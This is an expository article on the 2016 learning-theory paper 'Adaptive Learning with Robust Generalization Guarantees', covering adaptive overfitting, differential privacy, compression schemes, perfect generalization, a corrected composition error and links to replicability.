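# "Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees" (Cummings, Ligett, Nissim, Roth and Wu, 2016)

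## Overfitting from reused data and the remedies known by 2015

*Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* is a paper in learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms learn from data. Rachel Cummings, Katrina Ligett, Kobbi Nissim, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu presented it at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in June 2016. They ask which algorithms people can run on a dataset without the results helping anyone overfit to it later, which means finding patterns that hold only in that dataset.

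A *sample* consists of n data points drawn independently from an unknown distribution, the *population*. An analyst usually cares about the population but can measure only the sample. A learning algorithm takes a sample of labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis, a rule that predicts the label of any example. The hypothesis's sample error is the share of sample points it labels wrongly, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh point from the population. In the traditional sense, an algorithm *generalizes* if these two errors are close. It is (α, β)-generalizing if, for every population, they differ by at most α with probability at least 1 − β.

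When a hypothesis is fixed before anyone looks at the data, it is easy to guarantee with high probability that its score on the sample is close to its true score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values, limits the probability that the two differ by more than α to 2·exp(−2α²n), where n is the sample size. For k hypotheses fixed in advance, the probability that any of them has a gap larger than α is at most 2k·exp(−2α²n), so the sample size needs to grow only like log(k)/α². With 1,000 points and 250 such hypotheses, all the sample scores are within 7 percentage points of the true scores with probability at least 95%.

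The guarantee fails once the analyst chooses later analyses based on earlier results from the same sample. This is called *adaptive data analysis*, and most people work with data this way.

### A majority vote among random classifiers

Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether each of 1,000 data points is labeled 0 or 1. No rule can predict such labels on fresh data more than half the time. An analyst who cannot see the labels submits 250 classifiers, each of which guesses by coin flip on every point, old or new. The analyst learns what share of the sample each classifier got right and reverses all the guesses of any that scored below half, so that 49% becomes 51%. The analyst then predicts each point's label by a majority vote of the 250. The vote is right on about 65% of the sample and 50% of fresh data.

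A random classifier's score has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), about 1.6 percentage points here. Flipping every classifier that scores below 1/2 raises the average score to 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), or 51.3%. On any one sample point, the 250 votes therefore include on average 3.2 more correct ones than the 125 expected by chance. The standard deviation of that count is √k/2, about 7.9, so the surplus is 0.4 standard deviations and, by the normal approximation, the majority vote is correct about 65% of the time. In general, the surplus grows like k/√n and the standard deviation like √k, and their ratio is √(2k/(πn)). When k is small relative to n, the majority vote's accuracy on the sample exceeds one half by about (1/π)·√(k/n).

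The example adapts an attack on machine learning competition leaderboards from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). Entrants in these competitions submit lists of predicted labels and see a score. The original attack discards classifiers that score below half instead of reversing them. Blum and Hardt proved the √(k/n) growth for any leaderboard whose scores are accurate to within 1/√n, and the competition host Kaggle was publishing scores to five decimal places. In their simulation, the leaderboard scores were computed from 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels. The final submission scored well on those 4,000 but no better than random guessing on the other 8,000.

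Each of the 250 classifiers generalizes well by the traditional definition, but the vote fails after a single adaptive step. By the same formula, exact scores stay accurate to within α only if the sample size grows in proportion to k/α². *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives the same figure for *statistical queries* in general. A statistical query is a request for the population average of a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy.

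The standard protection is a holdout set, data that the analyst sets aside for checking results, but it works only once. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Science*, August 2015) simulated what happens when the analyst reuses it. The simulation generated 20,000 points, each with a coin-flip label and 10,000 attributes of pure noise, and split them into equal training and holdout sets. The analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both, then took the k attributes with the largest training correlations and let each vote according to the sign of its correlation. With k = 500, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, averaged over 100 runs, although its true accuracy was 50%.

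The threshold was only one standard deviation, so about one useless attribute in twenty, or some 500 out of 10,000, would pass both checks with the same sign by luck. Cross-validation, which averages over several ways of splitting the data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data points to pick the attributes and to evaluate the result.

### Noise and differential privacy

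The first general remedy came from research on privacy. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proposed that analysts should touch the sample only through algorithms with *differential privacy*, a property under which changing one data point barely changes the probability of any output. Formally, a randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one point and every set O of outputs,

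Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy, and the case δ = 0 has the name *pure* differential privacy.

The simplest private algorithm adds noise to an average. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, changing one of n data points moves the function's average over them by at most 1/n. Laplace noise of scale σ has a density proportional to exp(−|x|/σ), and shifting its centre by at most 1/n changes that density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/(σn)). The noisy average is therefore (1/(σn), 0)-differentially private.

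In the voting example, adding noise of scale 0.05 to each of the 250 scores makes each score 0.02-private and moves it up or down by 5 percentage points on average. The scores differ from one half by only about 1.6 points, so the analyst often reverses the wrong classifiers, and the vote's accuracy on the sample falls from 65% to about 55%.

A swapping argument explains why this works for any analysis. Suppose a private algorithm outputs a function φ from a sample containing x, and let z be a fresh point from the same population. Because the algorithm is private, swapping x and z barely changes the distribution of φ. So φ cannot be much larger, on average, on sample points than on fresh points. The expected gap between φ's sample average and its population average is at most e^ε − 1 + δ.

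That result about the expected gap had long been folklore among specialists. It still allows rare large gaps, and somebody who asks thousands of queries will meet rare events. Dwork and colleagues proved in their 2014 paper that a large gap is itself very unlikely. Bassily and colleagues then found a simpler proof with tighter bounds. It uses a thought experiment in which the private algorithm runs about 1/β times on independent samples, and a monitor who knows the population picks the run with the worst gap. The monitor works only on private outputs, and *post-processing*, meaning any further computation that does not touch the sample again, preserves differential privacy. So a version of the swapping argument covers the monitor's choice too. If single runs had a large gap with probability much above β, the monitor would nearly always have a bad run to pick, which the argument rules out.

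Cummings and colleagues restate the resulting theorem in terms of robust generalization. An (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm, given at least some constant times ln(1/δ)/ε² data points, generalizes robustly with parameters O(ε) and O(δ/ε). This means that nobody who sees the output can find a function whose sample average differs from its population average by more than a constant times ε, except with probability at most a constant times δ/ε.

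Adding noise to the answers makes the sample size needed for k adaptive queries grow as √k rather than k. To keep every answer's error within α, an algorithm can add noise of scale about α, which makes each answer 1/(αn)-private. Under *adaptive composition*, where an analyst runs several algorithms on one sample and chooses each after seeing the earlier outputs, the privacy parameters at worst add up. For small ε, a finer analysis shows that k answers, each ε-private, are jointly only about √k·ε-private, if one accepts a small δ. The k noisy answers are therefore jointly about √k/(αn)-private, and the theorem requires this parameter to be around α. Solving for n gives √k/α², leaving out logarithmic factors. For 10,000 queries at an error of 0.05, this is 40,000 data points, against 4 million with exact averages. The 2014 paper had a slightly worse bound of √k/α^2.5.

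In that first paper, Dwork and colleagues also found an algorithm whose required sample size grows only with a power of log k, so one sample is enough to answer almost exponentially many queries. Its running time is exponential in the number of attributes, and no algorithm can avoid this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

A holdout set can be reused more efficiently, because most checks on it should find no overfitting. The algorithm Thresholdout, from the *Science* paper, compares a function's average on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a slightly noisy threshold, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise and counts the query against a budget. The number of queries can be exponential in n as long as the number that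 overfit the training set stays below roughly n².

In the simulation with useless attributes and a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout reported accuracies that were off by up to 4 percentage points, and the overfitting disappeared. Dwork and colleagues then gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, and the same procedure still found a good classifier. These runs illustrate the idea more than they test the theorem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the longer account of the method, states that the simulation used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise and settings below what the proof requires.

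### Short outputs

The second remedy, from the same longer account, needs no noise. If an algorithm has only a few possible outputs, it cannot reveal much about the sample. Let R be the set of possible outputs, and suppose an adversary turns each output r into a function f_r. Each f_r exists before anyone draws the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and adding up the failure probabilities over all of R covers whichever output actually appears. With probability at least 1 − β, and ignoring a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, the gap between the sample and population averages of the adversary's function is at most

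α = √( ln(|R|/β) / (2n) ).

In the voting example, the analyst uses only one bit per classifier, whether it scored above or below half, so |R| = 2^250. For β = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 30 percentage points, about twice the gap the vote produces. Rounding the scores, even to a single bit, therefore does not prevent overfitting with 250 queries on 1,000 data points.

Keeping outputs short helps when most answers give no new information. The leaderboard algorithm of Blum and Hardt publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, they can improve only a limited number of times, so a whole competition has few possible transcripts. The error in the best score so far is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions, and in simulation a version of the voting attack produced only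 a small bias.

Limiting the length of an algorithm's output and requiring differential privacy are separate remedies, and neither implies the other. An algorithm that publishes one person's record in a few bits has a short output but isn't private, and a private algorithm can produce output of any length. Dwork and colleagues connected the two through max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the probability of any particular sample. Short outputs and pure differential privacy both keep an approximate version of max-information low. This approximate max-information adds up over successive algorithms, so an analyst can use both kinds of algorithm in one study and still bound the total.

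### The question left open in 2015

The holdout-reuse paper ends with the question of whether any method can give stronger guarantees than those known from differential privacy for averages of yes-or-no functions over a reused holdout set. Cummings and colleagues asked more broadly whether a private algorithm can solve every learning problem that some algorithm can solve safely under reuse. For statistics that a single data point can change greatly, short outputs already gave guarantees that privacy could not. But learning problems are judged by a classifier's error, which changes by at most 1/n when one of the n data points changes, and nobody had found a learning problem that could be solved safely under reuse but not privately.

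## Robust generalization and how compression schemes achieve it

Cummings and colleagues begin with the objection that a learner can generalize in the traditional sense even if it hides its whole training set in the hypothesis it outputs. For example, the *threshold function* h_x gives a number y the label 1 if y ≤ x and the label 0 if y > x. Suppose the data points are numbers with twelve decimal places. A learner finds a good threshold, say 0.73, and then encodes the entire sample in the digits from the twentieth decimal place onwards. The extra digits don't change the label of any possible data point, so the hypothesis is exactly as accurate as before. But anybody who knows the code can recover the sample and construct the function that is 1 on the sample points and 0 everywhere else. This function's average is 1 on the sample but close to 0 on the population, provided no single value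 is common in the population.

Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes the same trick with statistical queries. If the low-order digits of one exact answer reveal the sample, the sample average for the next query can be wrong by almost 1, whereas the voting attack needed 250 classifiers to produce an error of 0.15.

*Robust generalization* brings the later analyst into the definition. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-robustly generalizing if, for every population D and every adversary A, with probability at least 1 − ζ over the draw of the sample S,

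Pr[ A(M(S)) is a function h with |h(S) − h(D)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − γ,

for some ζ and γ that add up to δ. Here h assigns 0 or 1 to each example, h(S) is its average over the sample, h(D) is its average over the population, and the probability is over the random choices of M and A. In words, nobody who sees the output can overfit to the sample by more than ε, except with probability δ. The adversary may know the population and have unlimited computing power, but sees the sample only through M's output. The definition also covers prediction errors, because h can be the function that is 1 on exactly those labelled examples that some hypothesis gets wrong. An adversary who simply takes M's own hypothesis and returns its error function gives back the traditional definition.

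Post-processing M's output preserves robust generalization with the same ε and δ. If an adversary A could overfit after a procedure B transformed the output, then applying B followed by A would overfit from M's original output. The definition rules this out because it covers every adversary.

An algorithm that ignores its data and always gives the same output generalizes robustly, so robust generalization is only interesting when the algorithm is also accurate. Differential privacy and short outputs were the two known ways to get both. Cummings and colleagues added a third, which uses compression schemes, introduced by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1986.

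### Learners that keep a few examples

A *compression scheme* consists of two algorithms. The first selects k of the n training examples, and the second computes a hypothesis from those k examples alone. That hypothesis must have the lowest sample error that any hypothesis in the class can achieve.

For threshold functions, the learner needs to keep only one example. It keeps the largest positive example (the largest number labeled 1) and puts the threshold there. If some threshold function produced the labels, all other positive examples are smaller and all negative ones are larger, so the hypothesis makes no mistakes on the sample. If there are no positive examples, the learner can keep the smallest negative one and put the threshold just below it. For upright rectangles in the plane, four examples are enough, the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive ones. Some standard methods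 already have this form. Smith notes that d + 1 data points determine the final classifier of a support vector machine in d dimensions.

Cummings and colleagues proved that any algorithm that outputs only k of its n sample points generalizes robustly if k is small enough. A compression scheme computes its hypothesis from those k points alone, and post-processing preserves robust generalization, so the guarantee also holds for the hypothesis.

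Suppose a learner always keeps example 17, whatever the data. The other n − 1 points don't affect the output, so they are fresh test data for any function an adversary builds from it, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. A real learner uses all the examples to choose which one to keep. But it has only n choices, so adding up their failure probabilities, as for short outputs, bounds the probability of failure whichever one it chooses. With k kept points there are at most n^k choices, which adds only k·ln(n) inside the bound.

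The adversary does know the kept points and can pick a function that is atypical on them, such as one that is 1 only at the published threshold. Since they make up a share k/n of the sample, they add at most k/n to the gap. The proof in the paper gives

ε = √( 4k·ln(2n/δ) / n ) + 8k·ln(2n/δ) / n + k/n.

For one kept point and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.088 with 10,000 data points and 0.027 with 100,000.

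These figures are larger than necessary. The proof uses a textbook inequality that is sharper for functions with averages near 0, but that doesn't improve the worst case over all functions. Using Hoeffding's inequality at the same step gives √( (k·ln(n) + ln(2/δ)) / (2(n − k)) ) + k/n, which is 0.027 for 10,000 points and 0.009 for 100,000.

The learned threshold's own error is much smaller than either bound. Its true error exceeds α only if no sample point falls in a region of probability α just below the correct threshold, which happens with probability at most e^(−αn). For 10,000 points, the error is below 0.05% with 99% probability. The bounds are larger because they must also hold for every function that somebody might derive from the threshold.

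Smith found another proof, which connects compression to the 2015 result on short outputs. The proof depends on how much the output reveals about the points that the learner did not keep. The output itself can be long, since a kept point can be a real number with infinitely many digits. Averaged over outputs, seeing the k kept points raises the probability of any particular set of remaining points by at most a factor of "n choose k", the number of ways to choose k points out of n. If the learner keeps one point out of 10,000, that is about 13 bits, however many digits the point has.

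### Several learners on one sample

Compression learners keep their guarantee under adaptive composition. Suppose an analyst runs one learner, uses its hypothesis to choose the next, and so on. Anyone with all the kept examples can rebuild the first hypothesis, work out which learner the analyst chose next, rebuild its hypothesis, and continue to the end. The whole sequence is therefore post-processing of one combined set of kept examples, and the same bound applies with k equal to the total number of kept examples. Ten threshold learners run in sequence on 100,000 data points give ε of about 0.096. Nissim, Smith and colleagues later proved in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (2018) that robust generalization does not compose like this in general.

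Sharing the data among the ten learners gives no better bound than splitting it. If the analyst splits the 100,000 points into ten parts of 10,000, gives each learner its own part and allows each a failure probability of 0.001, the formula yields exactly the same 0.096. Either way, the sample size needed for a given ε grows in proportion to the number of learners, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the sample size needed to answer k queries with added noise grows only as about √k. Sharing is more convenient than splitting because each learner can use all the data and nobody has to decide in advance how many analyses there will be.

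### A task that no private algorithm can do

The threshold learner prevents overfitting but does not protect privacy, because it publishes a raw data point. If the sample consists of patients' blood values, the published threshold is one patient's exact value. If that value changes, the output changes with certainty, so the learner is not differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

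This alone does not answer the question left open in 2015, because some other algorithm might do the same job privately. For example, a one-bit report of whether most sample points are 0 or 1 generalizes robustly but isn't private, since changing one point can tip a close majority. Adding a little noise to the count makes the report private with little loss of accuracy. Separating robust generalization from privacy requires a task that no private algorithm can do.

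Cummings and colleagues found one in learning thresholds over an infinite domain with a *proper* learner. A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the class it is learning, which here means a threshold function. The impossibility result they used comes from *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (Bun, Nissim and colleagues, 2015). For thresholds over an ordered domain X, a private proper learner needs a number of examples that grows at least like log*|X|, so no finite sample is large enough when X is infinite.

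A learner restricted to short outputs also fails, because it can output only finitely many thresholds on the real line. If the population is split equally between two points that lie between neighbouring thresholds in this finite set, every function the learner can output gives both points the same label. Each of these functions therefore has a true error of one half if the correct threshold function separates the points.

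The proof by Bun and colleagues uses a simpler task, which is to output any value between the smallest and largest data points. Without privacy, any data point will do. They start with a distribution of datasets on which every private algorithm fails, and use it to construct another such distribution with one more data point per dataset and an exponentially larger domain. The lower bound on the number of data points therefore grows by one with each exponential increase in domain size, which produces the log*.

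The function log* counts how many times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from a given number, before the result is at most 1. For 65,536 the successive logarithms are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* is 4. It is 5 for every larger number up to 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. When X is the set of 64-bit numbers, which computers normally use, log*|X| is 5.

Private learners can come close to this lower bound. With pure differential privacy, the sample size must grow like log|X|, but allowing a small δ makes it much smaller. *Privately Learning Thresholds* (2019) describes how the best known sample size fell from about 8^(log*|X|) to 2^(log*|X|). Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*, reduced it to log*|X|, up to lower-order factors, with a proper learner. On any domain that a computer can represent,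 privacy therefore raises the required sample size by only a modest factor. The separation is mainly of theoretical interest and gives little practical reason to give up privacy.

Bun and colleagues left open whether a learner that may output any function could avoid the lower bound. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that it can't. They used Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees regular patterns in any large enough structure, to find a large part of the domain where the chance that the learner labels a point 1 depends almost entirely on how many of the m sample points lie below that point. If the learner is accurate, this chance must move between 1/3 and 2/3 somewhere along the sample, so it jumps by at least about 1/m at one sample point. Someone who could run the learner many times on the same data could find that sample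 point by binary search. Privacy limits how much repeated runs can reveal about one point, which limits the size of that part of the domain and therefore the size of the whole domain.

This proof requires δ to be below about 1/m². Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, extended the bound to any δ up to a constant divided by m. They also proved that privately learning boxes in d dimensions, on a grid with N values per axis, needs on the order of d·log*N examples.

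The gap also exists for learners that are not proper, and it extends well beyond thresholds. A class of hypotheses is learnable without privacy exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, and for thresholds it is 1. Private learning requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on someone who must predict labels one at a time. With thresholds on the real line, the opponent can keep asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval and declare every prediction wrong, so the dimension is infinite. Dharangutte and Sanyal report that a finite Littlestone dimension is also enough for private learning with a small δ.

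### Every learnable class

Robust generalization has no such exceptions. Cummings and colleagues proved that every class with finite VC dimension d can be learned from n examples with robust generalization. Both the gap and the excess error over the best hypothesis in the class are at most about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Learning from arbitrarily labelled data with excess error ε requires a sample of order d/ε² even without robustness, so requiring robustness increases the sample size by at most logarithmic factors.

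Cummings and colleagues say in their abstract that an earlier version of the paper had an exponential blowup in the sample size, which they conjectured was avoidable. The improvement came from compression schemes that are allowed to keep more examples as the sample grows. David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016), in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*, proved that every learnable class has such a scheme, of size about d·log(n) times a factor of order log(d·log(n)).

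The scheme uses *boosting*, a method for combining many weak hypotheses into a strong one. A weak learner needs only about d examples to find a hypothesis that is right on two thirds of the sample, under any weighting of the sample points. A minimax argument from game theory then shows that some mixture of these hypotheses has at least about two thirds of its votes right on every sample point. Drawing on the order of log(n) hypotheses from this mixture is enough for their majority vote to be right on all n points. The scheme keeps the roughly d examples used to find each of these hypotheses. When no hypothesis fits all the labels, the scheme first discards the examples that the best hypothesis in the class gets wrong and compresses the rest. The result makes no more mistakes on the sample than that best hypothesis.

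Cummings and colleagues define compression schemes as proper, meaning that they output a hypothesis in the class. But the general scheme they rely on outputs a majority vote of hypotheses, which may not belong to the class. Their theorem is therefore safest to read as a result about learners that may output any function. The separation between robust generalization and privacy still holds, because their threshold learner is proper.

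Plain subsampling is simpler and always proper. The learner keeps m random examples and outputs the hypothesis in the class with the lowest error on them. An excess error of ε requires m of order d/ε². The compression bound then gives a gap of about √(m·ln(n)/n). Setting this gap equal to ε gives ε of order (d·ln(n)/n)^(1/4), the rate in the paper.

This rate is pessimistic because the bound allows the choice of examples to depend on the data, and a random choice does not. For a random choice, the gap is only about m/n + 1/√n, and balancing it against the error gives a rate of (d/n)^(1/3). For d = 10 and a million data points, ignoring constants and logarithms, the fourth-root rate is 0.06, the cube-root rate is 0.02 and the square-root rate from boosting is 0.003.

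For thirty years, nobody knew whether the size of a compression scheme had to depend on n. The first scheme with a size independent of n came in 2016, but its size was exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduced the size to the order of d²·log²(d) examples, plus a few bits of side information, with a proof that an AI system found autonomously. This changes little for robust generalization, because the boosting scheme is still smaller unless n is at least exponential in d, and the bound on the gap contains a factor of ln(n) either way. The conjecture that a constant times d examples are always enough is still open.

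## Perfect generalization and its relation to differential privacy, 2016 to 2023

A robustly generalizing algorithm may still publish facts about its sample, such as one patient's exact blood value, as long as nobody can use them to overfit. Cummings and colleagues also defined a stricter property, *perfect generalization*. Under it, the output reveals almost nothing about the sample that somebody who knew the population could not have produced without it. The definition uses a *simulator*, a random procedure that knows the population but never sees the sample. An algorithm M is (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing if every population D has a simulator Sim_D such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample S, every set O of outputs satisfies both

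Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Sim_D ∈ O] + δ and

Pr[Sim_D ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S) ∈ O] + δ.

The parameters ε and δ measure closeness as in differential privacy, and β is the share of unusual samples that the definition does not cover. Perfect generalization requires any two typical samples to lead to similar outputs, even if they have no points in common, whereas differential privacy requires this only of samples that differ in one point.

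Cummings and colleagues interpret perfect generalization as privacy for a whole dataset. Suppose several hospitals draw their patients from the same population. If a hospital publishes a statistic with differential privacy, it hides each patient's data. With perfect generalization, it also hides whatever is peculiar to its records as a whole, such as an infection rate that was above the regional average by chance. The statistic can still reveal the regional average.

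Perfect generalization requires much more noise than differential privacy. In a hospital's 10,000 records, one patient changes the infection rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so Laplace noise of scale 0.0002 is enough for differential privacy with ε = 0.5. But chance alone can move the hospital's rate up to 1.6 percentage points away from the population's, even excluding the most unusual 1% of samples. Hiding that difference with the same ε requires noise of scale about 0.033, which is about 160 times as much.

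Perfect generalization implies robust generalization. The simulator's output is independent of the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to any function that an adversary builds from it. The real output has nearly the same distribution, so the probability that the function's sample average differs from its expected value by more than α is at most β + δ + 2e^ε·exp(−2α²n). With 10,000 points, ε = 1 and β = δ = 0.005, a gap of more than 1.8 percentage points has a probability below 2%. A fairly large ε does little harm because it affects only the failure probability, whereas the general theorem for differential privacy allows a gap proportional to ε.

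### A learner for finite classes

Many learning tasks are still possible under this definition. For a finite class H of hypotheses, Cummings and colleagues give a generic learner that picks a hypothesis h at random, with probability proportional to

exp( −ε·√n·err(S, h) / √(2·ln(2|H|/β)) ),

where err(S, h) is the sample error. Hypotheses with low error are therefore more likely, and the preference grows with √n. The simulator uses the same formula with true errors in place of sample errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − β, every hypothesis has a sample error within √(ln(2|H|/β)/(2n)) of its true error. Replacing one error by the other then changes the exponent by at most ε/2. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 contributes at most another ε/2, so the two distributions are within a factor of e^ε of each other.

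The learner comes within α of the best error in the class, with probability at least 1 − γ, if the sample size is at least

n = 6·(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/γ))³ / (ε²α²).

For 1,000 hypotheses, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and γ = 0.05, this is about 714,000 examples, whereas ordinary learning needs about 2,100. Tracking the error terms more closely gives a smaller constant and reduces the figure to about 290,000, which is still more than a hundred times the ordinary requirement.

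Most of this loss of accuracy comes from the factor √n in the exponent. A differentially private learner of the same kind can use n/2 instead, because one data point changes a sample error by at most 1/n. With 2,100 examples and ε = 1, its random choice adds less than one percentage point to the sample error with 95% probability, much less than the perfectly generalizing learner's choice adds.

The learner also works for infinite classes if the domain X is finite. A class with VC dimension d can label such a domain in at most about |X|^d ways, so d·ln|X| replaces ln|H|. When both the class and the domain are infinite, perfect generalization can be impossible, and the proof uses a conversion to differential privacy.

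### Turning a perfectly generalizing algorithm into a private one

The conversion treats the dataset as a population. It draws n points at random, with replacement, from the n points in the dataset and runs the perfectly generalizing algorithm M on the result. If M has parameters (β, ε, δ), with β < 1/(2e) and ε ≤ ln 2, the new algorithm is (4ε, 16δ + 2β)-differentially private.

Suppose two datasets differ in one point. A resample of either one misses that point with probability about 1/e, or 37%, and any resample that misses it is equally likely to come from either dataset. At most a share β of resamples is unusual for each dataset. Since 2β is less than 1/e, some resample misses the differing point and is typical for both datasets. M's output on this resample is close to both datasets' simulators, so the simulators are close to each other. A typical resample of one dataset is therefore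 linked to a typical resample of the other by four steps, each adding ε. The unusual resamples account for the 2β, so β must be as small as the δ wanted for privacy.

The conversion keeps a learner accurate even when no hypothesis fits all the labels. M finds a hypothesis that is nearly the best for the dataset and, with enough data to learn at all, nearly the best for the population. Any learning task of this kind that is impossible with differential privacy is therefore also impossible with perfect generalization. The lower bound for private threshold learning also applies to perfect generalization, so no proper learner for thresholds on an infinite domain generalizes perfectly.

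Resampling is necessary because a perfectly generalizing algorithm need not itself be private. Cummings and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that reads n bits and outputs "Strange" if the first half are all 1 and the second half all 0, and "Normal" otherwise. The strange sample appears with probability at most 2^−n for any population, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million. A simulator that always outputs "Normal" matches the algorithm exactly on all other samples, with ε = δ = 0. But changing one bit of the strange sample changes the output with certainty, so the algorithm is no more private than the threshold learner. After resampling, even the strange dataset leads to "Strange" with probability at most 2^−n, so changing one bit changes that probability by at most 2^−n.

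Some perfectly generalizing algorithms are not differentially private, so when Cummings and colleagues call perfect generalization the stronger notion, they are comparing the tasks that algorithms can solve under each definition.

### What a private algorithm guarantees for whole samples

In the other direction, a private algorithm does generalize perfectly, but with a larger ε. If M is (ε, 0)-differentially private and has a finite set R of possible outputs, it is perfectly generalizing with δ = 0 and

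ε′ = ε·√(2n·ln(2|R|/β)).

For ε = 0.01, n = 10,000, β = 0.01 and two possible outputs, ε′ is about 3.5, so the probability of an output can differ from the simulator's by up to a factor of 32. Reducing ε′ to 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.0003.

Two unrelated samples can differ in all n points, and replacing them one at a time could change the logarithm of an output's probability by as much as nε, or 100 in this example. For random samples, most of the changes cancel. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions other than averages, shows that the logarithm usually stays within about ε√n of its mean. The simulator in the proof gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of that mean.

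A noisy majority vote shows that the factor √n is unavoidable. The algorithm computes the share of 1s among n bits, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/(εn), and reports whether the result is above one half. It is (ε, 0)-differentially private. Suppose half of a population carries a gene variant, and two hospitals with 10,000 patients each run the algorithm with ε = 0.1. By chance, 49% of patients at the first hospital and 51% at the second carry the variant, each only two standard deviations from the mean. Because the noise has a scale of only 0.1 percentage points, the first hospital reports a majority of carriers with a probability of about 1 in 44,000, while the second does so almost every time.

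The report protects each patient well but reveals which hospital it came from. A simulator's output has to be close to the reports from both hospitals, which with β = 0.01 and δ = 0 requires an ε′ of at least 5.3. The general formula gives 35 for this case. The example proves that ε′ must grow in proportion to ε·√(n·ln(1/β)), so only the constant in the formula could be improved.

These results are for pure differential privacy. When δ is above zero, Cummings and colleagues proved only the worst-case bound, which multiplies ε by n and δ by n·e^((n−1)ε). They suspected that the true factor for ε was again about √(n·ln(1/β)) but left the question open.

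### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper, from February 2016, contained an adaptive composition theorem for perfect generalization that was almost as strong as the one for differential privacy. For a sequence of k algorithms, each (β, ε, 0)-perfectly generalizing, the theorem gave a total ε of about √k·ε and a probability of kβ of drawing a bad sample, one for which the guarantee fails. The proof added up the k failure probabilities, which is valid if all the algorithms are fixed in advance. But in adaptive use, the choice of the next algorithm depends on earlier outputs, which depend on the sample, and each possible choice has its own set of bad samples.

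A small example shows how this step fails. Suppose one algorithm ignores the data and publishes a random pattern of n/2 ones and n/2 zeros. A second algorithm then outputs "Strange" if the sample matches that pattern exactly and "Normal" otherwise. For any fixed pattern, there is one bad sample, with probability at most 2^−n, so adding the bounds for the two algorithms gives a total probability of bad samples of at most 2·2^−n. But every balanced sample can produce its own pattern followed by "Strange", and no other sample can produce that output. With δ = 0, no simulator can match all the balanced samples, which occur 8% of the time with 100 fair coin flips. A tiny positive δ would cover them, but the February theorem allowed an arbitrarily small δ in this case.

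In the published paper, Cummings and colleagues thank Adam Smith and Raef Bassily for comments on adaptive composition and for pointing out an error in an earlier version. The June version takes its composition result from *Typical Stability* (Bassily and Freund, 2016). Bassily and Freund had independently arrived at nearly the same definition, which they call typical stability. Their definition also covers data points that are not independent, such as the nodes of a graph, and perfect generalization is the special case with independent points. Typical stability also covers statistics that one data point can change without limit, as long as they are rarely far from their mean. Bassily and Freund's algorithms add noise in proportion to a statistic's confidence interval, as in the infection rate example.

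Bassily and Freund point out that earlier outputs effectively change the distribution of the data, so simply adding the failure probabilities is inappropriate. At each step, their proof removes the pairs of samples and outputs for which the next algorithm would not be close to its simulator, and it bounds the total probability removed by induction. The joint distribution of the sample and the outputs is therefore close to what it would be if they were independent. Converting this into a statement about nearly every individual sample increases the failure probability to roughly its square root.

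The corrected guarantee is much weaker. For 100 algorithms with ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−10, and a composition slack of 10^−10, the February theorem gave a total ε of 0.69 and a β of 10^−8. With Bassily and Freund's theorem, the total ε is 2.1, and both β and δ are about 0.8%. An analyst combining many perfectly generalizing algorithms must therefore start with extremely small failure probabilities.

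The error did not affect the generic learner, the resampling conversion or the √n results, because they do not use composition. The June version also includes the improved sample size for robust learning, a change unrelated to the error.

### Replicability and the equivalence of 2023

*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) connected perfect generalization and differential privacy to *replicability*, which Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell had introduced in 2022. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples from the same population, using the same random coins, produce identical outputs with probability at least 1 − ρ. This looks much stricter than perfect generalization, which requires only similar output distributions.

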